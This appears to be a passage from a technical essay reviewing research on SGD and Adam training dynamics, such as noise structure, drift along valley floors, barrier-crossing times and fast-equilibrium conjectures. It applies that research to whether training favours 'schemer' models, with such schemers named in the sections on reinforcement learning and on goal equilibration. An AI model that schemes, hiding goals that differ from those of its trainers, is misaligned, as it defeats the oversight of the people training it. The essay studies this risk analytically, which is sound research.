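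The spectrum of noise strengths looked almost the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and Chaudhari and Soatto concluded that the noise hardly depends on the parameters. This is only weak evidence that the 1/D effect is small, because the noisy directions could change as the network moves while their strengths stay the same, and the measurements did not compare separate low-loss regions.

We can write any stationary density as exp(−Φ/T) by defining Φ as −T times the density's logarithm. When the noise isn't uniform, Φ replaces the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto show that SGD in general minimizes the average of Φ minus T times the *entropy*, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads over parameter space. SGD therefore still favors larger volumes when the noise is uneven, but it trades volume off against Φ instead of the loss, and two networks with the same loss can have different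 values of Φ. Their proof assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists, which is a substantial assumption when 98% or more of the directions have almost no noise.

Uneven noise can also keep the network circulating around a minimum. Suppose a valley has curvature 1 along one parameter and 3 along the other, and the noise in the two parameters has equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian tilted relative to the valley. Its density stays constant, but the runs on average keep moving in ellipses around the minimum, completing a lap about every 13 units of time. A displacement along the gentler axis decays in about 1 unit. If the noise in the two parameters is uncorrelated, the runs don't circulate, even when the variances are unequal.

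Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops in a small network trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. They trained it for 100,000 passes through the data and saved the parameters after each pass. The changes from one pass to the next contained slow oscillations, and the parameters stayed correlated over very long intervals. Loops would produce these patterns, but a slow drift that had not finished would too, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network was moving in loops.

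They also give an example in which the motion settles into a cycle around a saddle point, the lowest point of a pass between two valleys. They chose the force in this example directly, and it is not the slope of any loss function, so the example illustrates what uneven noise might do in principle but doesn't show that any network behaves this way. The change from the loss to Φ alters the odds of each goal. Circulation matters less to those odds because it moves runs along surfaces of equal density.

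### Drift along a valley floor

Large networks usually have connected sets of equally good solutions, and noise can move a network along such a set in a consistent direction. Consider a valley whose floor runs along x, with loss

L = a(x)y²/2

The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where y = 0, but the valley is narrower where a is larger. The slope along x, a′(x)y²/2, is zero on the floor, but noise keeps pushing the network off the floor to both sides. Because y² is positive on either side, the slopes do not cancel. On average, they push the network toward the wider part of the valley at a rate of a′(x)/2 times the variance of y.

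With uniform noise at temperature T, the variance of y is T/a, so the push is the slope of (T/2) ln a. The noise also moves the network at random along x. The push and this random motion together give a density along the floor proportional to 1/√a, which is the width factor in the Gibbs distribution. In the ideal case, this drift therefore produces the preference for volume within a single valley.

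The result changes if the noise comes from the labels (the correct answers in the training data). Blanc, Gupta and colleagues studied training in which every step adds a fresh random error to the label, in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). The noise variance in each direction is then proportional to the curvature in that direction. In the valley above, this makes the variance of y the same everywhere, so the push is proportional to a′ itself. The floor has no curvature along x, so no noise acts in that direction. The network slides to a point where a is lowest and stays there.

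Suppose the floor has a stretch of length 1 with a = 1 and a stretch of length 10 with a = 4. The Gibbs weights are 1 and 10/√4 = 5, so the longer, sharper stretch holds 83% of the probability. Label noise would instead move the network into the gentler stretch every time, provided the curvature falls steadily along the way.

When there are several steep directions, the two kinds of noise also depend on different measures of sharpness. Uniform noise favors a low product of the curvatures, and label noise favors a low sum (the *trace* of the Hessian). For example, a point with curvatures 1 and 100 has a product of 100 and a sum of 101, while a point with curvatures 40 and 40 has a product of 1,600 and a sum of 80. Under uniform noise, the first point has four times the Gibbs density of the second, but label noise favors the second.

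Blanc and colleagues prove that a network with zero training error is stable under label noise if and only if it locally minimizes, among such networks, the average squared gradient of its output. This quantity roughly measures how much the output changes when the parameters change. In one experiment, they trained two-layer networks on 12 points in the plane. Five random starts without label noise produced five different curves through the points, while ten random starts with label noise all led to simple curves made of straight segments.

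Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to any kind of noise. They follow SGD for a number of steps proportional to 1/η², long enough for the slow drift to cover a real distance, and derive an equation for its motion along the floor as η goes to zero. For label noise, the equation contains only a drift toward a lower trace. For uniform noise, it contains random motion along the floor and a drift toward a lower product of curvatures. (They print this drift at twice the strength that their general theorem implies. The theorem's value is the one that agrees with the Gibbs distribution.)

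The result applies to a simple model in which only a few of the d inputs matter and training must find them. SGD with label noise finds them from almost any starting point, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of d. Ordinary gradient descent from a large starting point needs a number proportional to d, because it never moves far from where it began.

Training with label noise can therefore lose its dependence on the starting point without favoring larger regions of parameter space. The proofs require the experimenter to add errors to the labels, but Blanc and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset in which every input appears twice with two different answers. Natural text is somewhat like this, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. Blanc and colleagues also suggest that other data that a network can't fit exactly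 might have a similar effect, but they do not prove it.

### Symmetries leave nothing to spread over

Many networks contain pairs of parameters u and w that affect the output only through their product, so multiplying u by a constant and dividing w by it changes nothing. Let g be the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the product uw. An SGD step on that example replaces u with u − ηwg and w with w − ηug. Squaring and subtracting gives

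(u² − w²)_new = (1 − η²g²) × (u² − w²)

If ηg is 0.1 at every step, the difference shrinks by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps only 0.004% of it remains. So SGD drives the two parameters toward equal size, even though the loss is the same at all points with the same product.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) proves a general version of this result, called the law of balance. In a test with one such pair, gradient descent with added uniform noise wandered without limit along the curve of equivalent points, while SGD converged to the balanced points. The two methods behaved differently because each example's gradient respects the symmetry, so batch noise has no component along the curve.

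Ziyin and colleagues find an exact stationary solution for a network whose output is x times a sum of products of parameters. For each product that doesn't shrink to zero, the factors end up equal in size, and the products are also tied to one another. The stationary distribution therefore sits on a set of zero volume, like a line in a room, whereas the Bayesian posterior has positive density everywhere.

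The *KL divergence* is the usual measure of how badly one distribution matches another. It is infinite when the first puts positive probability on a set where the second puts none. Here it is infinite in both directions, because SGD's distribution and the posterior each put all of their probability on a set where the other puts none.

This infinity exaggerates the difference in behavior. The points u = 2, w = 3 and u = w = √6 compute the same function, so moving from one to the other cannot change a model's goals. We should account for this redundancy when comparing the volumes of different kinds of network, because extra rescalings enlarge a network's parameter volume without making SGD more likely to find it.

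Two features of the same solution do affect behavior. In the two-layer case, the products that survive keep fixed ratios to each other throughout training, so the final parameters always depend partly on the starting point. A network that starts with every parameter at zero also stays there. The stationary distribution is therefore not unique.

The other feature is a critical noise level. When the parameters are near zero, each step multiplies them by a random factor. If the noise is strong enough, the product of these factors shrinks over many steps, even when the average slope favors growth. In the two-layer case, this happens when the ratio of learning rate to batch size exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], where E is the average over the data and Var is the variance. If x has variance 1 and y is x plus independent noise of variance 1, the threshold is 1/3. Above the threshold, the parameters collapse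 to zero and the network learns nothing, even though zero is not a minimum of the loss.

The model is far simpler than a practical network. Ziyin and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units and ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input. The noise in the two layers balanced as predicted, though their sizes matched only approximately.

### When the noise disappears

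The most serious problem for equilibrium arises when a network can fit every training example perfectly, a condition called *interpolation*. Every example's gradient is then zero at the solution, so it no longer matters which examples a batch contains.

Suppose a parameter's best value is zero on every example, and an SGD step multiplies the parameter by 0.9 on half of the examples and by 0.7 on the other half. The path is random, but after 100 steps the parameter has typically shrunk by a factor of about ten billion. The noise shrinks with it, so no spread around the minimum remains.

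In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) compared networks on either side of this condition. They trained two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network with 8 channels could not fit all the training images, but the one with 64 channels could. Each run used a batch size of 128, 1.6 million steps and a constant learning rate. They also kept the parameters on a sphere of fixed radius, because their size would otherwise alter the effective learning rate.

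They used the physics definition of temperature, which is the change in energy divided by the change in entropy. For the energy, they used the average training loss. They estimated the entropy from 1,000 successive snapshots of the parameters, using the distances from each snapshot to its 50 nearest neighbors. Snapshots that lie farther apart indicate a wider distribution and so a higher entropy.

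In the small network, the loss and entropy settled at values that rose with the learning rate, as did the estimated temperature. The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout the run, and the temperature fell toward zero.

The rising temperature is weaker evidence for a Gibbs distribution than it may appear. For each learning rate, Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose a temperature at which the observed loss minus temperature times entropy was lower than for runs at other learning rates. The testable prediction was that such a temperature exists over a wide range and rises with the learning rate. The results matched this prediction, but they don't show how probability divides between separate regions with the same loss. The entropy estimate may also be biased because there are so many dimensions.

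The large network also did not quite reach the ideal of vanishing noise. The gradients of individual examples shrank more slowly than the average gradient, roughly as its 0.78th power. Under exact interpolation the power would be 1, and it came closer to 1 when they trained on fewer images. They could not tell whether the noise in the full experiment would eventually vanish or level off. They also note that many foundation models, the large models trained on vast datasets, cannot memorize all their data, so noise would persist in those models.

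In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (November 2025), the same four researchers and two colleagues studied networks whose output depends on the direction of the parameter vector but not its length. Normalization layers often give parts of a network this property. Weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters, and the length settles where this shrinking balances the outward push of the noise. For uniform noise, the theory gives a Gibbs distribution over directions, with a temperature proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

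They tested the theory on a narrow version of ResNet-18, a common image network, with 43,692 parameters, and trained it for a million steps per run. They chose a narrow network partly to keep it from fitting the training data exactly. The length of the parameter vector followed the predicted formula except at large learning rates and weight decays. The entropy also changed with learning rate and weight decay as predicted, to within about 3%.

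That agreement doesn't show that the distribution was a Gibbs distribution of the loss. The entropy prediction follows from the length formula and the assumption that the distribution over directions depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay, so any potential Φ would pass the test. For real networks, the researchers replace the loss with an unknown Φ, and for that reason they don't run two of their four tests.

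### A model that already behaves optimally

If the noise is exactly zero across a valley floor, training stays at whatever point it reaches there. Any distribution over the floor is then stationary, so volume has no special role. The equation of Li, Wang and Arora gives the same result, because every term contains the noise covariance, so the predicted motion is zero when the covariance is zero. In practice, according to Blanc and colleagues, training stops near the first solution it finds, which depends largely on the starting point.

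Reinforcement learning can produce this situation directly. A common method for language models samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average score from each. The difference, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update favors or discourages an answer. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds neither slope nor noise to the reward-based update.

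Suppose a group has eight answers, each of which succeeds independently with probability q. All eight rewards are equal with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is less than 1% at q = 0.5, about 92% at q = 0.99 and about 99% at q = 0.999. As the model approaches perfect performance, fewer prompts change it. If it performed perfectly on every prompt, its goals would stop changing, whatever they were.

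Other methods keep some noise. If an algorithm multiplies each answer's gradient by its raw reward, without subtracting an average, a model that always earns a reward of 1 still receives updates. These updates average to zero over the possible answers, but each one moves the parameters unless the model always gives the same answer. The choice of algorithm could therefore determine whether a perfectly rewarded model's goals can still change.

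Even then, the noise can't push the network directly from one goal to another if the change affects no output in training. If every network along a continuous path gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every training prompt, then moving along the path doesn't change the loss or reward. Every example's gradient, and therefore the noise, has no component in that direction. The network can still drift along the path because of jitter in other directions, as in the valley above, but this drift favors lower sensitivity to the parameters and needn't favor volume.

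Carlsmith asks whether a schemer's goals crystallize once it earns full reward. Under plain SGD with vanishing noise they would, but so would the goals of every other kind of model. In practice, a model usually trains on a mixture of tasks and doesn't earn full reward on all of them. Updates from the unsolved tasks change parameters that the solved ones also use. Weight decay or a penalty for departing from an earlier model can also move the parameters, so they freeze completely only if all three stop.

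### Adam

Developers usually train language models with *Adam* or a close variant rather than plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then moves the parameter by

−η × m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter with large gradients therefore gets a smaller effective learning rate.

Adam's division by √v partly evens out the noise. If noise dominates the gradients and its variance is nine times as large along one parameter as along another, SGD's effective temperature is also nine times as high along the noisier parameter. Adam's is only three times as high, because dividing by √v removes one factor of the noise's standard deviation. Dividing by v instead would make the temperatures equal. Mandt and colleagues derived this correction for recovering the Bayesian posterior.

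Adam also changes which solutions the slow drift favors. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) analyzes Adam's drift near a connected set of minima at a constant learning rate. With label noise, SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures, whereas Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along individual parameters. In the earlier comparison, if the curvatures lie along the parameter axes, the square roots sum to 1 + 10 = 11 at the point with curvatures 1 and 100, and to about 12.6 at the point with curvatures 40 and 40. Adam therefore favors the first point, while SGD favors the second.

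In experiments by Li, Wen and Lyu, this helped Adam find solutions that use only a few inputs, with less data than SGD needed. It gave no advantage in factoring a matrix into a few components, which calls for a different kind of simplicity. They also discuss an earlier result by Cattaneo and colleagues that Adam without batch noise tends to *increase* sharpness at typical settings. The two results are compatible because the earlier one leaves out this noise and covers a shorter period. Adding ordinary momentum to SGD, by contrast, leaves the slow drift unchanged.

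Adam can also keep a network moving where SGD would stop. √v shrinks with the gradients, so the steps stay about the same size until the gradients are comparable to ε. When m keeps 90% of its value at each step, a common setting, random gradients of steady typical size produce typical steps of about 0.23η.

If the gradients become exactly zero, as when all the responses within each group earn the same reward, Adam's running average of gradients, m, fades much faster than √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients, and the steps soon stop. But if a usable gradient still arrives on one step in a thousand, v shrinks between arrivals, and at common settings the first step after each arrival is about 2.5η, where η is the learning rate. Near-perfect performance therefore shrinks Adam's updates less than SGD's, so an argument that goals stop changing under SGD may not apply to a model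 trained with Adam.

### Learning-rate decay

Most training runs also lower the learning rate toward the end, which lowers the temperature. If the network could move between regions quickly enough, its distribution would shift toward lower loss as the temperature fell, and volume would matter less. Otherwise, the odds of being in each region stay where they were when crossing became too slow.

In the first example of two regions, where A was larger but had a slightly higher loss, cooling from T = 0.01 to T = 0.001 cut the odds in favor of A from about even to almost zero. But if the network stops crossing between the regions when T falls to 0.01, the odds stay about even through the rest of the cooling. We would therefore greatly underestimate the influence of volume if we judged by the final learning rate alone.

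Lowering the learning rate over training also limits the slow drift along a valley floor. Each step adds drift proportional to η², so the total depends on the sum of the squared learning rates. Lowering the rate linearly to zero gives a third as much drift as keeping it at its starting value for the same number of steps. The common cosine schedule, which follows half a cosine wave down to zero, gives three eighths as much. If the rate falls as 1/k at step k, the sum stays finite however long training lasts, and the network may stop partway along the floor.

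In the normalized networks of the November 2025 study, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 at first cuts the temperature by the same factor. Weight decay then shortens the parameter vector, so each step turns it further, and the temperature rises to a tenth of its original value. The number of steps this adjustment takes is on the order of one divided by the product of the new learning rate and the weight decay. With a new rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005, that is about two million steps, longer than the study's runs.

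## How long would equilibration take?

Equilibration across all of parameter space would probably take far longer than any feasible training run, because the network would have to pass through higher loss to get from one low-loss region to another. The time this takes grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. Where a path of equally low loss connects two regions, the network can drift between them, and the time grows only with the square of the distance. Some simpler properties, such as the length of the parameter vector, equilibrate much sooner.

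### Crossing a barrier

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate how many steps SGD needs to reach the deepest valley of a loss landscape. They build on their earlier analysis of the long-run distribution and find an expected time of about

exp(E/η)

where E depends on the starting point, the landscape and the noise. For uniform noise of variance σ² and a single barrier of height ΔL, E is 2ΔL/σ². The exponent E/η is then ΔL/T, the height of the barrier divided by the temperature.

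For example, crossing a barrier of height E = 0.1 takes about exp(10), or 22,000, steps at η = 0.01 and about exp(100), or 10^43, steps at η = 0.001. By the same estimate, a run of N steps can cross barriers up to about T × ln N high. At T = 0.001, a million steps are enough for a barrier of 0.014 and a billion for one of 0.021, so a thousand times more training raises the limit by only half.

These figures leave out a multiplying factor, which matters less as η approaches zero but can be large at realistic values. For one parameter, with a curvature of 1 at the bottom of the valley and −1 at the top of the barrier, the textbook formula for the Langevin equation has a factor of 2π/η. At η = 0.01 that is about 630, which raises the estimate from 22,000 steps to 14 million. With many parameters, the factor also depends on the width of the pass. A pass 1% wider than the valley along each of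 1,000 directions shortens the crossing by a factor of about 21,000, and a pass narrower by the same proportion lengthens it by the same factor. In a large network, the width of a pass could therefore matter as much as its height.

Azizian and colleagues tested the exponent on a modified version of the three-hump camel, a standard test surface with two parameters. Their version has three valleys in a row, with the shallowest in the middle, the deepest on one side and one of intermediate depth on the other. They started SGD near the middle valley 500 times at each learning rate η and counted the steps until it came within 0.01 of the deepest point. The time grew exponentially with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data almost as well as the best-fitting line (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The times fell into two groups, roughly according to whether SGD went straight to the deepest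 valley or entered the intermediate one first.

The predicted exponent depends on the climb from the bottom of the trap to the pass that leads to the deepest valley, even though SGD did not start in the trap. Suppose, for example, that T is 0.001 and the loss is 0.002 in the starting valley, 0 in the trap, 0.006 at the pass into the trap and 0.010 at the pass into the deepest valley. Ignoring the multiplying factors, SGD needs about exp(8), or 3,000, steps in the starting valley to cross to the deepest valley, but only exp(4), or 55, to fall into the trap. So it falls into the trap about 55 times before it crosses. Each stay lasts about exp(6), or 400, steps, so SGD spends about exp(10), or 22,000, steps in the trap in all.

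If the pass into the trap is raised to 0.012, SGD enters the trap in only about one run in seven, but each stay lasts about 163,000 steps, so the trap again adds an average of 22,000 steps per run. A higher pass makes entry rarer but stays longer, and the two effects cancel. The mean time depends on whichever trap within reach adds the most steps on average, rather than on the easiest route. But the mean can be a poor guide to a typical run. In this second case, most runs never enter the trap and finish in about 3,000 steps.

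Reaching the deepest valley differs from equilibrating, but the two are closely related. When two valleys are equally deep, as with models that earn equal reward, the odds of being in each settle in about the time it takes to cross from one to the other once.

Large networks may have few high barriers. Azizian and colleagues mention results showing that sufficiently wide networks with suitable random starting values reach the lowest possible loss without the exponential wait. To reach equilibrium, the network must also visit all the regions of lowest loss often enough for their probabilities to settle.

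### Moving along a valley floor

Suppose a path of equally low loss connects two regions, and noise pushes the network randomly along it. Random steps partly cancel, so after n steps the network has typically moved √n times the size of one step. As another illustration, if each step moves the network 0.0001 along the path, covering a distance of 1 takes about 10^8 steps. Halving the learning rate η halves each step and quadruples the number of steps needed. The slow drift toward flatter parts of a valley floor also takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², so neither kind of motion requires the exponentially long time needed to cross a barrier.

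A network can move far from its starting point without exploring much of parameter space. If each training step moves it randomly by 0.0001 along each of a million directions, the total length of a step is 0.1, and the network is about 1 away from its starting point after only 100 steps. But it needs about 10^8 steps to move 1 along any particular direction, such as one that separates two goals.

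A valley floor can also slow a network by narrowing, even if the loss never rises. For example, two wide stretches of floor might be joined by a neck, with each stretch 1% wider than the neck along each of 1,000 directions. Under uniform noise, the network is about 21,000 times less likely to be at a given position along the neck than at one in the wide stretches, and the crossing slows by about the same factor. Lowering the temperature doesn't increase this factor, because it comes from volume alone. The same differences in volume that would make a large region likely at equilibrium can therefore delay equilibrium.

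### Networks remember where they started

In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) average networks to check whether SGD forgets its starting point. If it did, two networks from far-apart times in one run would be no more closely related than networks from two different runs.

Li, Lyu and Arora trained PreResNet32, a 32-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for thousands of passes through the data. Averaging the parameters of two networks from the same run raised test accuracy by about two percentage points, and averaging kept helping for about ten times the usual length of training. Earlier studies had found no such benefit from averaging networks with different starting points. They conclude that SGD doesn't mix in parameter space within a normal training budget.

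The network also had not settled into the Gaussian equilibrium of a single valley. In that equilibrium, the average distance between two snapshots of the parameters stops growing once they are far enough apart in time. In the experiment, this distance kept growing until it was comparable to the length of the parameter vector.

The averaging test is good evidence that where a run ends up still depends on where it started, but it doesn't identify the obstacle to equilibration. Averaging takes the midpoint of a straight line, and two networks with a bad midpoint might still have a curved path of low loss between them. The test is also sensitive to differences that don't affect behavior. Exchanging two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, but averaging the original with the rearranged version can produce a much worse network. Two runs might therefore fail the test even if their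 starting points no longer affect their outputs.

### The fast equilibrium conjecture

Li, Lyu and Arora propose that outputs do equilibrate quickly. Their *fast equilibrium conjecture* covers networks with normalization layers trained with weight decay. They conjecture that the probability distribution of a network's output on one input, taken over many runs, becomes nearly independent of the starting point after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. They exclude pathological starting points, such as a network whose hidden units are all permanently inactive.

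Equilibration takes about as long as the length of the parameter vector takes to settle. If the strength of the noise stays roughly constant, the gap between the fourth power of the length and its final value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps, so the gap shrinks by that factor every 5,000 steps. Li, Lyu and Arora noticed that training and test errors settled soon after the length did.

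In their most direct test, they trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using three schedules. The first kept both the learning rate and the weight decay at 0.1. The second started with four times the learning rate, and the third with four times the weight decay. Both then lowered those values in stages until all three schedules had the same product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ. From then on, the average training and test errors over 500 runs of each schedule were nearly the same.

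They also compared how often each test image received each label under the different schedules. The average difference kept shrinking as they included more runs, as expected if the true difference is near zero and most of the measured difference is due to chance. When they trained all the networks further with a lower learning rate and no weight decay, the error curves again coincided. This led them to a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the early history stays irrelevant even after more training under new settings.

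The test is less demanding than it looks. With the learning rate η and weight decay λ both at 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is only 100 steps, and the weight decay is 200 times the 0.0005 they used for CIFAR-10. MNIST is also an easy dataset, and most networks label most of its images correctly. On CIFAR-10, they used five different random schedules for the first 500 passes and identical settings after that. The networks ended up with similar accuracies and lengths, and all reached about 95% test accuracy after the learning rate was lowered a final time. This comparison did not check whether the networks made mistakes on the same images.

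Finally, they tested the timescale on VGG16, another image network. After it had settled, they divided the learning rate by ten and multiplied the weight decay by ten, which kept the product ηλ the same but cut the effective step size to a tenth of its equilibrium value. The step size recovered in a time almost exactly proportional to 1/(ηλ). This supports the predicted timescale for the step size. It is weaker evidence that the network forgets what it has learned, because the change affected only the step size.

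### Equilibrium within one basin

In 2022, Li, Wang and Yu, in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, gave what they call a partial proof of the conjecture. They assume that the networks of lowest loss form one connected set, that noise acts in every direction along this set, and that training starts where the downhill path leads to it. In the limit of small ηλ, the network's position on the set approaches the same distribution from every such starting point. The number of steps is

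ln((2λ/η)(e^(2τ) − 1) + 1) / (4ηλ)

where τ is the time, in rescaled units, that the limiting random motion takes to mix over the set. Li, Wang and Yu acknowledge that τ is unknown. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 18,000 steps for τ = 1 and about 510,000 for τ = 100. The time is thus proportional to 1/(ηλ) for small values of the product, but the multiplier could be large if the valley floor is long or has narrow necks.

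They also trained PreResNet32 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.8. Accuracy and parameter length settled within 100 passes. They then took networks from different points in the run, lowered the learning rate to 0.001 and trained each for another 1,000 passes. Networks from much later in the run reached significantly higher test accuracy than the one from the 100th pass. Something about the network had therefore kept changing after both measures settled, which counts against Li, Lyu and Arora's use of parameter length as a sign of equilibrium.

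The result changes if the landscape has several *basins*. A basin is the set of points from which the downhill path leads to the same valley floor. *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points* (Wang and Wang, 2022) analyzes normalized networks with uniform noise and isolated minima. The network first descends toward the bottom of its starting basin, then spreads out into a Gibbs distribution within that basin in a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Crossing between basins takes a time exponential in 1/√(ηλ).

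Between the second and third stages, each basin holds about the same share of the probability as it did at the start. Suppose that 70% of runs start in basin A and 30% in basin B, while the global Gibbs distribution would put 25% in A and 75% in B. The shares stay at 70% and 30% throughout this period, which can last far longer than any practical training run. Volume affects where a network ends up within its basin, but the starting distribution determines which basin that is. (If the starting distribution gives larger basins more weight, volume still matters, but no equilibration is involved.)

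The gap between the two timescales widens quickly as ηλ falls. The temperature in these networks is proportional to √(ηλ). Suppose the temperature is 0.01 when ηλ is 0.0001, and the barrier between two basins is 0.1 high. Spreading within a basin then takes on the order of 10,000 steps, and crossing the barrier takes about 22,000, ignoring any multiplying factor. If ηλ falls to 0.000001, the temperature falls to 0.001. Spreading then takes on the order of a million steps, and crossing takes about 10^43.

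Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, extend this result to uneven noise and to basins with connected floors. From almost every starting point, the network approaches a distribution that depends on its basin but not on where in the basin it started. They describe the equilibrium reached in a realistic amount of training as "local in space and temporary in time". They also discuss experiments by Draxler and colleagues suggesting that the minima found in training lie in a connected, fairly flat region. That region still contains saddle points, so it may consist of several basins.

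Both proofs for connected floors require noise in every direction along the floor. Batch noise never pushes a network in a direction that leaves every training output unchanged, because each example's gradient respects the network's symmetries. The proofs therefore don't apply to a floor on which all the networks behave identically in training. Li, Wang and Wang consider the noise requirement natural because the random choice of batches has nothing to do with a network's symmetries, but the gradients restrict the noise whichever batches are chosen.

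Li, Wang and Yu avoided this difficulty in their toy test by adding Gaussian noise themselves. Their model had ten parameters, and its solutions formed a circle. They did 60 runs at each of three learning rates, and the runs spread around the circle at the predicted rate.

### Would goals equilibrate along with outputs?

Li, Lyu and Arora state their conjecture for inputs from "some input domain", which they don't specify. Their experiments used ordinary test images, which resemble the training images. For an AI system, the counterpart would be tasks like those in training, on which a training saint and a schemer may give the same answers. If one training schedule produced schemers in 10% of runs and another in 60%, but both kinds of model gave the same answers on all such tasks, the two output distributions would match exactly and comparing them wouldn't reveal the sixfold difference.

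A few revealing inputs wouldn't help much if the comparison averages over the whole test set. If one input in 10,000 separates the two kinds of model, a 50-percentage-point difference on that input adds only 0.00005 to the average difference.

The theorem of Li, Wang and Yu is stronger in this respect because it concerns the direction of the parameter vector, which determines a normalized network's output on every possible input. Where its assumptions hold, the distribution of goals within a basin would also equilibrate. However, the assumptions fail along any path that changes behavior only on inputs that never occur in training. If two goals also produce slightly different outputs on training inputs, noise can act on the difference, but the models with those goals may then differ in loss as well.

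Researchers could test this more directly by training many networks, under different early schedules, on data that two rules fit equally well, such as images in which shape and color always agree. They would then count how many networks follow each rule on images where shape and color conflict. If the proportions still depended on the early schedule after many multiples of 1/(ηλ), outputs on ordinary inputs would be a poor guide to whether preferences between such rules had equilibrated.

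### Slower than ordinary random motion

The estimate for movement along a valley floor assumed that distance grows with the square root of time, as it does for a particle in a fluid (*Brownian motion*). *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) found slower movement late in training by fitting the distance the parameters had moved to a power of time. Brownian motion would give an exponent of 0.5.

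Hennick and De Baerdemacker took three small language models that had already trained to convergence and continued training them on the same data. The exponents were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49 for the models with 1, 15 and 33 million parameters. They also fine-tuned three image networks with an adaptive optimizer and then with SGD at a low learning rate, and the exponents were 0.004, 0.004 and 0.001. Doubling the distance from the starting point takes four times as long at an exponent of 0.5 and about eight times as long at 0.33. At 0.004 it takes about 10^75 times as long, so the image networks had effectively stopped moving away.

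An exponent near zero can mean that a network has reached equilibrium within one valley, that its noise has vanished, or that its learning rate is tiny. In each case, the network stops getting farther from its starting point. The exponents therefore measure how slowly the networks moved but can't establish whether they had equilibrated.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker explain the slow movement by comparing parameter space to a porous material such as soil. The learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero, describes the room available for movement. The *spectral dimension* describes how fast SGD spreads into that room. In their theory, the exponent of the movement is the spectral dimension divided by twice the learning coefficient.

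This explanation has less support than the slow movement itself. The paper calculates the spectral dimension from the measured exponent and the estimated learning coefficient, so the three numbers agree by construction. It also tests the prediction that the spectral dimension never exceeds the learning coefficient, which, given the formula, is the same as predicting that the exponent never exceeds 0.5.

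If their equation is right, slow movement also changes how the deviation from equilibrium shrinks. It falls as a power of time, whereas in an ordinary Langevin process it eventually falls by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If distance moved grows as t^(1/3), the standard theory of such equations implies that the deviation falls as t^(−2/3), so each further tenfold reduction requires a run about 32 times as long as the one before.

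Within a region where the learning coefficient is nearly constant, the equation leads to a local steady state in which the density has the Gibbs form, with a temperature that depends on how easily SGD can move there. To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks on the "moons" problem, which is to separate points in two interlocking crescents. They also sampled the Bayesian posterior with Welling and Teh's method, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the probability under SGD and under the posterior sampler. SGD favored one cluster more strongly than the sampler did. After they corrected SGD's distribution for how accessible each region was, the two distributions almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

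Part of this agreement comes from fitting, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the correction's adjustable length scale by testing how well different values made the theory match SGD's actual distribution. The posterior sampler also has to cross barriers, so it could miss the same regions as SGD. Even perfect agreement between the two would not show that either had reached a global equilibrium. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that an approximate steady state exists, and leave to future work how long SGD takes to equilibrate and what happens if it never does.

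### Present-day training runs

Developers train large language models in stages. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict text, usually in a single pass through most of the data, with a learning rate that falls toward the end. *Post-training*, which includes reinforcement learning, is typically shorter and uses lower learning rates. The calculations below use round numbers to illustrate the scale and don't describe any particular model.

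Most of the theory in the preceding sections concerns SGD, but *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) derives similar timescales for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The paper models the weights of a single neuron and treats the gradients as pure noise. In this model, the gap between the squared length of the weight vector and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is about 17,000 steps. The vector's alignment with its original direction decays by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 steps at the same settings.

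Kosson and colleagues found that the predicted lengths and rates of turning held well in a variety of networks. But in a real network, the average slope keeps pulling useful weights back into place, so a neuron can reach its equilibrium length and turn at a steady rate while the network as a whole stays in the same low-loss region.

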